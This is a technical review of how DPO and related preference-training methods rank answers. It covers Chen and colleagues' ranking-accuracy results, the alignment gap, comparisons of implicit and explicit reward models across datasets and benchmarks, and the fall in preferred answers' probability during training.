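Chen and colleagues list results for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to several with 7 billion parameters. Four had gone through preference training: Zephyr and Tulu 2 with DPO, and Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT with RLHF. They drew 1,000 examples from each of six datasets and compared the probabilities of whole answers. They then repeated the comparison with the average probability per token, which removes the direct penalty on long answers.

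The list includes Zephyr and Tulu 2 both before and after DPO. The table shows ranking accuracy in percent on four of the datasets. HH-RLHF contains the dialogues used in the first DPO experiments, Stanford Human Preferences contains Reddit replies ranked partly by upvotes, AlpacaFarm has several human votes on each pair, and Synthetic Instruct consists of machine-written pairs.

| Dataset | Zephyr, per token | Zephyr, whole answer | Tulu 2, per token | Tulu 2, whole answer |
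|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 49.5 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 46.7 → 46.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 43.9 → 42.5 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 | 23.4 → 23.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5 → 54.3 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct | 94.3 → 95.1 | 78.9 → 79.6 | 94.3 → 94.4 | 77.8 → 77.7 |

DPO changed each of these figures by less than 1.5 points. The high scores on Synthetic Instruct have little to do with preference training, since GPT-2 reached 81.5% per token without any. The test on UltraFeedback and a set of Stack Exchange answers was stricter, because the model had to put all the answers to a prompt in the right order. No model did this for more than 3.5% of UltraFeedback prompts, where a random order of four answers would be right 4.2% of the time.

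These results mostly concern new data, since neither model trained on all of these datasets. They are also a weaker measure of quality than they seem. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, yet most whole-answer scores are well below that, largely because preferred answers tend to be longer and each extra token lowers an answer's probability. On AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B Chat and the much older and smaller GPT-2 both scored 40.2%, although Llama 2 writes much better.

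Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from the averaged probabilities. The corrected score therefore doesn't describe the distribution that people sample from in practice.

Ranking accuracy also depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. Suppose a user needs advice, and a policy gives good advice 99% of the time and replies "You're welcome" the other 1%. If the advice is spread evenly over a billion possible wordings, each one is about 10 million times less probable than "You're welcome". On a pair where annotators preferred one of these wordings to "You're welcome", the policy would be scored as wrong, even though it nearly always does what they wanted.

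The low scores of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT may reflect a mismatch between the test and the training method, as well as a failure to learn. In RLHF, the policy never trains on the dataset's pairs, so training doesn't directly push it to reorder two answers that other models wrote. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how preference training works, partly because it motivated the design of many such methods. They don't recommend it as a measure of model quality.

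### The gap between measured and ideal accuracy

Even a perfectly trained policy would order some pairs wrongly, as the formula for the optimal odds showed. Chen and colleagues used that formula to calculate the share of pairs such a policy would order correctly, which they call idealised ranking accuracy. The alignment gap is the difference between this figure and the measured ranking accuracy.

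The formula needs the share of people who prefer each answer, which most datasets don't report. AlpacaFarm has four votes on each pair, so the team calculated the gap on that dataset. A vote of three to one gives human odds of 3. For unanimous votes, they gave the losing answer a share of 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the odds about 1,000. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the median, lowest and highest results.

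| Model | Measured, per token | Ideal median (range) | Measured, whole answer | Ideal median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100) | 42% | 99% (90–100) |
| Tulu 2, DPO | 53% | 97% (87–100) | 42% | 99% (91–100) |
| Gemma IT, RLHF | 54% | 73% (73–97) | 40% | 93% (67–100) |
| Llama 2 Chat, RLHF | 53% | 97% (87–100) | 40% | 99% (91–100) |

The gap to the median ranges from 19 to 59 points, but the ideal figures for whole answers look too high. The lowest figure in each range should be the one for β = 10, which holds the policy closest to the reference model. At that setting, even a unanimous vote only doubles the reference odds, because 1,000 to the power 1/10 is about 2. Zephyr's fine-tuned starting model ordered 41.5% of the pairs correctly. To reach 90%, the policy would have to correct nearly half of all pairs, and it could only correct those where the starting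 model favoured the wrong answer by less than a factor of two. Whole answers usually differ by far more than that. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 47 in the log-odds.

The per-token ideals give human preferences much more weight than they have in the objective that DPO and RLHF optimise, because the calculation averages the reference model's log-probabilities per token but uses the human odds without scaling them down.

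At realistic settings, tuned models probably rank answers less accurately than the ideal policy would. With β at 0.1, a three-to-one vote shifts the log-odds of the whole answers by 11 and a unanimous vote shifts them by 69, enough to correct many wrongly ordered pairs. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how strong people's preferences are. The reward scores that Yang and colleagues used implied almost even preferences. With those scores, the ideal policy would order only 54.5% of pairs correctly, so a model that scored 54% would almost match it.

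### What happens to wrongly ordered pairs during training

A direct test is to track how a model ranks the same pairs throughout training. Each pair's length and wording stay fixed, so they can't explain a change in its ranking, though they still affect how hard the ranking is to reverse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, then trained them with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each. They used five passes through the data for GPT-2 and Pythia and one for Llama. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model, and β for the two smaller ones.

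They then took 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after about one pass through the training data. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

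The training loss still fell steadily, because DPO widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order and narrowed the gap on many pairs in the wrong order without reversing them. At the best checkpoint, most of the pairs that each policy ordered correctly were ones its reference model had already ordered correctly. These were training pairs, so the result concerns how well DPO fits its data rather than how well it generalises. It comes from one dataset, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

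### How low the loss has to fall

Their theorem gives the exact loss at which the order of a pair changes. Let c be the reference model's error, measured as its log-odds in favour of the rejected answer. The policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This holds because the difference between the two implicit rewards equals β times the sum of c and the policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred answer. When the policy assigns the answers equal probability, its log-odds are zero, so the difference is βc.

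The table gives the threshold at β = 0.1 for errors in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. It also gives the weight that DPO still puts on the pair when the order changes.

| Reference error | Odds for the rejected answer | Loss needed | Weight on the pair at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | even | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 148 to 1 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | 485 million to 1 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
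| 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If both answers have 200 tokens, DPO can correct an error of 20 nats by making each token about 5% more probable in the preferred answer and 5% less probable in the rejected one. The pair still has about a quarter of its initial weight when the error is corrected. With an error of 50 nats, the weight falls to about a seventieth of its initial value, so other pairs are likely to dominate training long before the order changes.

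A smaller β keeps the weight higher. At β = 0.01, the loss only has to fall to 0.598 to correct an error of 20 nats, although the policy must move just as far. IPO has a stricter limit because its target gap is only 5 nats at τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's error is larger than the target gap, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still ranks it in the wrong order.

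The threshold describes when a pair's order changes, but not why training stops short of it. The hardest pairs in HH-RLHF suggest another cause. In one, the user says they will check a review site to see whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is just "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model favoured the short reply by 458 nats.

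After DPO, the average loss on this pair had risen to 3.05. At that loss the pair's weight is about 0.95, nearly twice its initial value, so a shrinking weight can't explain the rise. Other examples must have outweighed it. The label is also debatable, since many users would be content with the short reply. Chen and colleagues note that the easy pairs are much shorter than the hard ones and generally have less ambiguous labels.

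### Later measurements

No published study appears to have repeated the full survey on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest check is by Yuan and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on UltraFeedback. After DPO, the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 55.9% of evaluation pairs, measured over whole answers and not corrected for length.

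They also tested a changed loss, Hybrid-DPO, which treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected answer. This removes the error c from the threshold, so those pairs keep a weight of at least one half until the model ranks them correctly. With otherwise identical settings, ranking accuracy rose to 60.4%, which left about four in ten pairs in the wrong order despite a loss designed to correct them.

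In the experiment where Yang and colleagues deliberately made Llama 3 8B Instruct worse, between 53% and 60% of pairs started in the wrong order. They also measured the share of pairs that DPO had improved relative to the reference model but that the policy still ordered wrongly. This share rose from zero early in training as the implicit rewards became correct. Under DPO, many of these pairs then stayed just short of switching to the right order, but with the extra margin in CPO, most of them switched.

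Some recent accuracy figures are higher but may not be comparable. For example, *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports a pairwise accuracy of 66.5% for ordinary DPO on Qwen3-8B, but this may be the accuracy of the implicit reward.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues tested whether correcting more pairs led to better writing, using checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B saved during one pass of DPO. For 500 training prompts, GPT-4 compared each checkpoint's answers with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling at that stage, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising test loss, was absent.

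A second experiment multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor from 0 to 2, where 0 removes the reference model and 1 is ordinary DPO. With a factor of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. With smaller factors, the model moved further from its starting point and the two measures no longer did so consistently.

Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. This fits the SimPO experiments, where raising the target margin kept improving reward accuracy after the win rate had started to fall. However, the evidence on ranking accuracy is limited, because both experiments used one small model, one dataset and one automatic judge.

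Later changes to the loss also show that a model can write better answers without correcting the hardest pairs. Hybrid-DPO puts more weight on pairs that the reference model orders wrongly, and its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons (this figure matches DPO's ranking accuracy only by coincidence). *FocalPO* (2025) does nearly the opposite, reducing the weight of pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. It also improved on DPO, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points higher on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 in tests by Yuan and colleagues on four Mistral and Llama 3 models.

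## Tests on new data: the implicit reward against a separate reward model

The implicit reward leaves out what a policy inherited from its reference model. The reward's accuracy on unseen pairs is therefore a more direct test than ranking accuracy of whether DPO learned a preference that applies to new cases.

Some training pipelines also use the implicit reward to judge answers. A developer can sample new answers from a DPO model, score them with the model's own implicit reward and train on the resulting pairs, without building a separate reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two answers' implicit rewards to choose training pairs. It argues that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward can still be inaccurate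 on new answers, even though it comes from the same network as the policy.

Test pairs can differ from the training data in several ways. The prompts may change, for example from Reddit posts to news articles. The prompts may stay the same while the answers change, because another model wrote them or someone reworded them. Or the domain may change, as when a model trained on chat has to judge code. Testing on another public dataset usually mixes these changes, so it can show a loss of accuracy without showing which change caused it.

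### Similar on familiar data, weaker on new data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models and explicit reward models from the same starting models on the same pairs. They used three starting models and three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two models' answers. They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, using three random seeds throughout. The table gives reward accuracy in percent.

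| Starting model | Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
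| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On data like that used in training, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model had almost the same average accuracy, and the explicit model scored higher in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets it scored higher in more than 90%, and Lin and colleagues report a mean gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7. Both lost much more accuracy than the mean gap when moved to new data, about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit model.

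The result is less one-sided for individual datasets. The paper gives individual results only for Gemma 2B, and the explicit model was ahead in 11 of those 15 cases, so the 90% figure probably counts averages over the five datasets. The implicit reward was slightly better when trained on Arena and tested on UltraFeedback or Nectar, another chat dataset. Its largest deficits, of nearly 5 points, included those when it was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar or Arena. The average gap for this model is 2.1 points when calculated from the individual results but 3.7 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

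Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the answers separately, again with Gemma 2B. For the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which the same annotators had judged. For the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model did better in both tests. But it already led by 2.7 points on UltraFeedback's original answers, so the second test is weaker evidence that new answers harm the implicit reward more.

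In the first DPO experiments, DPO's lead over PPO in writing summaries grew after the same switch from Reddit posts to news articles. A DPO model can therefore write relatively good summaries of a new kind of text even if its implicit reward scores them less accurately than a separate reward model would.

### Using the rewards to label new answers

Lin and colleagues tested whether a gap of 3 points affects training. They took a Gemma 2B model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and had it write eight answers to each new prompt. For each prompt, they used a reward to pick the best and worst answers as a new preference pair for another round of DPO. One series of runs used the model's implicit reward, and the other used a separate reward model trained on the same original pairs.

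| Win rate against GPT-4, length-corrected AlpacaEval | Implicit reward as judge | Explicit model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After one round of new pairs | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| After two rounds | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The new pairs added 3.8 points with the explicit model and 1.0 with the implicit reward. This is the most practical evidence in the paper, but it comes from one small model, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Accuracy may also not be the only cause of the difference. A separately trained model makes different mistakes from the policy, while the implicit reward is likely to give high scores to errors the policy already makes.

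### Were both sides tuned equally?

Lin and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for DPO, using three learning rates, three values of β and one to three passes through the data. They tried only nine for the explicit reward model, because it has no β. They chose the settings with the best validation accuracy for the Gemma models on UltraFeedback and reused them everywhere else. With Gemma 7B, the listed DPO settings scored between 78.1% and 80.5%, and the explicit model's scored between 80.0% and 81.4%.

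Choosing the settings this way was fair for familiar data, but it did not select for accuracy on new data. The chosen settings gave DPO two passes through the data and the explicit model one, and an extra pass may encourage a model to memorise its training answers. The paper does not report how DPO performs on the other datasets after one pass.

The results for Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, where the tuning was most direct, also give little sign that the implicit reward is especially weak on new data. It scored 2.6 points lower than the explicit model on familiar pairs and only 1.3 points lower on new ones. The clearest reversals came after training on datasets for which nobody had tuned the settings. After training on HH-RLHF, Gemma 7B's implicit reward scored 3.6 points higher than the explicit model on familiar pairs but 2.0 points lower on new ones. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain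 the whole gap, since the explicit model had the higher average in all nine rows, but better settings could change the size of the gap.

### Learning from meanings and learning from words

The two rewards generalise differently even though they share their data, loss and starting network. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each reward computes its score.

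As a language model reads a prompt and an answer, it turns them into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation, written h. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. If the representations stay fixed, one training step on a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l changes the reward of any other answer y′ to a prompt x′ in proportion to

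$$h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]$$

The new answer gains reward if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either. Suppose "yes" is preferred to "no", and their representations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). If "certainly" has the representation (0.8, 0.3) and "nope" has (−0.7, 0.4), their rewards change by 1.6 and −1.4 times the step size. The model now gives "certainly" a higher reward than "nope", although neither was in the training data.

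The implicit reward comes from token probabilities, which the language model calculates by comparing the hidden representation of the text so far with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training on "yes" against "no" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The odds between "certainly" and "nope" therefore stay the same as in the reference model, and their implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers with fixed hidden representations. On pairs of unseen tokens, the implicit reward does no better than chance, while an explicit reward model can succeed if the representations are well organised.

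With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Tokens that a new answer shares with a preferred answer tend to raise its reward when they appear in similar contexts. But different tokens that would fit in the same place can lower it, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. If training makes "sure" more likely after "the answer is", "certainly" may become less likely there. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

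Razin and colleagues tested this with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time training all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Preferred answers agreed, in wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The implicit rewards and the separate reward models both scored 100% on these wordings, including on statements they had not seen. The team then tested new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

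This is an extreme case, with only 80 training prompts, four wordings on each side and 50 passes through the data. Answers in a real dataset vary far more, so it is harder to tell good ones from bad by a few words.

### Rewording compared with a change of domain

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased UltraFeedback's test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The team checked 40 paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the original meaning.

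The table shows average accuracy in percent over the six models and three random seeds.

| Test pairs | UltraFeedback training, implicit | UltraFeedback training, explicit | RewardMATH training, implicit | RewardMATH training, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
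| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardBench code | 83.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 60.4 |

After training on chat, the explicit models did better than the implicit rewards on all four versions of UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards matched the explicit models on RewardMATH and clearly beat them on the mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench. Across these three tests from other domains, the implicit rewards averaged 72.0% and the explicit models 62.1%. After training on mathematics, the implicit rewards again did much better on code.

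The chat results support the token explanation less directly than they seem to. The explicit models led by 10.6 points on the original test answers and 10.8 on the paraphrases, and their lead narrowed on the translations. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test answers already express familiar kinds of content in new words, which would explain the gap on those answers. But an implicit reward that had simply learned less from the data would produce much the same pattern.

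The mathematics results distinguish better between the two possibilities. Both kinds of reward scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%, so the two were equally accurate on pairs from the training source but not on similar problems from another source.

Even here, scores may depend on writing style as well as correctness. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024) that the preferred solution in these pairs is a human-written reference and the other is a model's faulty attempt, so a reward can score well by favouring the way people write mathematics. This might explain both the explicit models' near-perfect score after mathematics training and the implicit rewards' surprisingly good score after chat training.

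The gap on UltraFeedback's own test pairs is much larger than in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, where it was at most 2.7 points. The amount of data may be the reason. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs for one or two passes, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five. Models that nearly memorise a small dataset may depend more on particular words. In the study by Razin and colleagues, both kinds of reward ended with more than 99% accuracy on the training pairs, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The pattern also held for Llama 3.1 8B at other learning rates and values of β, but Razin and colleagues did not look for the best settings for each kind of reward separately.

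*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that the implicit reward generalises poorly, especially under distribution shifts. The later results suggest a narrower claim, that the implicit reward is usually worse than a separate reward model on familiar kinds of content in unfamiliar words, but can be as good or better in a new domain. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for its advantage there.

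### Does a judge have to learn to write?

An older explanation for the gap is that a DPO model has to generate answers as well as judge them. In many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. On this view, the implicit reward does worse because the model must learn the harder task first.

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO model can judge answers correctly without becoming good at generating correct ones. It can put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin δ without making correct answers more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as they were under the reference model. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a DPO model could judge every solution correctly and still solve the problem only once in 45 million attempts.

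They also tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the preferred answer was a valid route and the rejected answer was an invalid one. After training on 1,000 such pairs, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the valid route a higher implicit reward in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model. They then asked the DPO model for one route through each training and test network, and none of its 1,200 answers was correct.

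The experiment shows that judging an answer does not always depend on being able to generate one. The two abilities may still interfere with each other in ordinary language tasks, where good answers are much less clear-cut. The experiment also concerns only the accuracy of the reward, so the ease of judging may still help explain why online training often produces better policies, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

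They tested two further explanations on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was that the implicit reward adds up scores from every position in the answer, while an explicit model normally uses only the representation at the final position, which draws on the whole answer. But explicit models that averaged the representations from all positions kept their advantage. The second was that the implicit reward includes a reference model, but removing it did not close the gap either.

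Another variant used as its reward the probability the language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. It behaved like an explicit reward model, with 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.6% on the reworded and translated versions. This model also works through token probabilities, but it always scores the same token, whatever words the answer uses. That fits well with the explanation based on words.

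### Public benchmarks and larger models

Benchmarks cover many more models than these experiments, but they usually compare finished models trained on different data. RewardBench tests whether a reward ranks a verified good answer above a worse one in chat, safety and reasoning. It also includes test sets from older preference datasets, such as HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models could do well on the main tests but poorly on these older sets. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, trained with DPO, scored 76.1 overall but only 52.8 on the older sets, where the leading separate reward models, most of them far smaller, scored between 71 and 75.

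Some of the separate reward models may have trained on datasets much like the older test sets, which could explain part of this gap. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their matched Gemma 2B models on RewardBench, and the result depended on the training data. The explicit reward model led by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 after UltraFeedback, but the implicit reward led by 3.8 after Arena.

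Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report the main contrary result in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones by the same model, such as an account of Schrödinger's cat that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". It also varies length and formatting, so that a wrong answer sometimes looks more polished than the right one. They compared 13-billion-parameter DPO models and classifiers (explicit reward models) trained on the same four datasets.

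| Training data | Classifier | DPO, implicit reward | DPO, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward scored higher on all four, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This may be consistent with the other studies, because more than half of the benchmark's questions are about mathematics or code, a new domain for models trained mostly on conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the reference model helps, and accuracy did fall sharply when they scored answers by the policy's probabilities alone. But these policies were trained with a reference model, so removing it only for the test mostly shows how far a policy's probabilities can differ from its implicit reward.

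More recent evidence favours the explicit model when the task is to match an answer to what a user asked for. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models answer the same question in four different styles, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for a legal document and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The correct ranking of the answers changes with the prompt, so always scoring long or formal answers higher does not help.

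The tests included two released 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3, one a separate reward model and the other trained with DPO. The reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model's implicit reward. It picked the right answer out of four 39.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the implicit reward and 25% for guessing. The gap in pairwise accuracy was about 9 points on chat and safety and 5 on reasoning. The two models were not trained for a matched comparison. Language models also wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the gap might be different for real users' preferences.

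Newer benchmarks provide little evidence about implicit rewards, because developers now mostly use other kinds of judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used mostly new prompts from real users and four answers per prompt, which lowered scores by about 20 points on average. The 21 leading models it lists all appear to be separately trained reward models or language models prompted to act as judges. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compared only classifiers and generative judges, and found classifiers did better overall.

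It is unclear whether the gap between DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model persists in larger models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the average gap on new data fell from 3.7 points with Gemma 2B to 1.4 with Gemma 7B, but it was 3.2 with Mistral 7B. On RewardBench's older preference sets, Tulu 2's score rose only from 49.5 with 13 billion parameters to 52.8 with 70 billion. There appears to be no published comparison of the two kinds of reward, trained on the same data, with models above 13 billion parameters. These studies also tested only DPO, so they do not show how well KTO's implicit reward would judge new answers.

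## Training records: why preferred answers can become less probable

Reward accuracy depends only on the difference between two answers' implicit rewards, so it can rise while the model becomes less likely to write either answer. DPO training logs often show the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widening, which lowers the loss, while the log-probabilities of both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the drop in the preferred answers' probability "likelihood displacement", because the lost probability has to go to other answers. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred answers below its starting value.

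Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then trained them with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of both answers in the data and of several others, including ChatGPT's rewordings of those two.

The preferred answers became steadily more probable during supervised fine-tuning. During DPO they became less probable, and the rejected answers fell faster. Rewordings of preferred answers also fell, but more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones. Because the models had never trained on these rewordings, the difference shows that they had learned something about which kind of answer people preferred. None of the answers that Ren and Sutherland tracked became more probable during DPO, and they fell further when the model had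 gone through more supervised fine-tuning.

### A loss that measures only the gap

The DPO loss is the same whether the preferred answer becomes more or less probable, as long as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers is the same. The table shows an example with β = 0.1, where both answers start with a log-probability of −100.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | DPO loss |
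|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer rises | −90 | −120 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Both answers fall | −110 | −140 | 30 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the model is 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before training, but its loss is as low as in the row above.

Some fall in the log-probability of preferred answers is unavoidable if the reference model already writes answers like them. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of those answers, by 0.42 even for the ideal policy in the earlier three-answer example. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes them more typical of the reference model, which may be why longer fine-tuning leads to a steeper fall.

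This does not explain why the preferred answer in a particular pair becomes less probable. DPO's gradient pushes that answer's log-probability up as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's down. If each answer had its own parameters, the preferred answer would become more probable. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers with similar meaning. When the experiment combined pairs from many prompts, updates for one pair also changed the probabilities of related answers to other prompts. The paper suggests that this interference may cause displacement.

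### Answers that resemble each other

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) linked the fall in probability to pairs that differ by only a few tokens. Suppose the preferred solution is "4 × 6 = 24, so she has 24 apples" and the rejected one is "4 × 6 = 26, so she has 26 apples". The upward and downward pushes on "4 × 6 =" cancel exactly, because those tokens have the same context in both answers. DPO raises the probability of "so she has" after "24" and lowers it after "26". Because these two contexts are very similar, much of the decrease may carry over to the preferred answer.

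Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short answers and few examples. They trained three models to give one-token answers to prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. After a pass of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

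| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "yes", and "no" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "yeah" and variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
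| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "maybe", "no", "never" and variants of "sure" |

Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" did little harm, because the probability moved to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, even though both answers meant the opposite. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had not gone through the fine-tuning stage.

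Their explanation again involves the model's hidden representation of the text so far. A token is more probable the better its vector matches this representation. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the difference may point in an unexpected direction.

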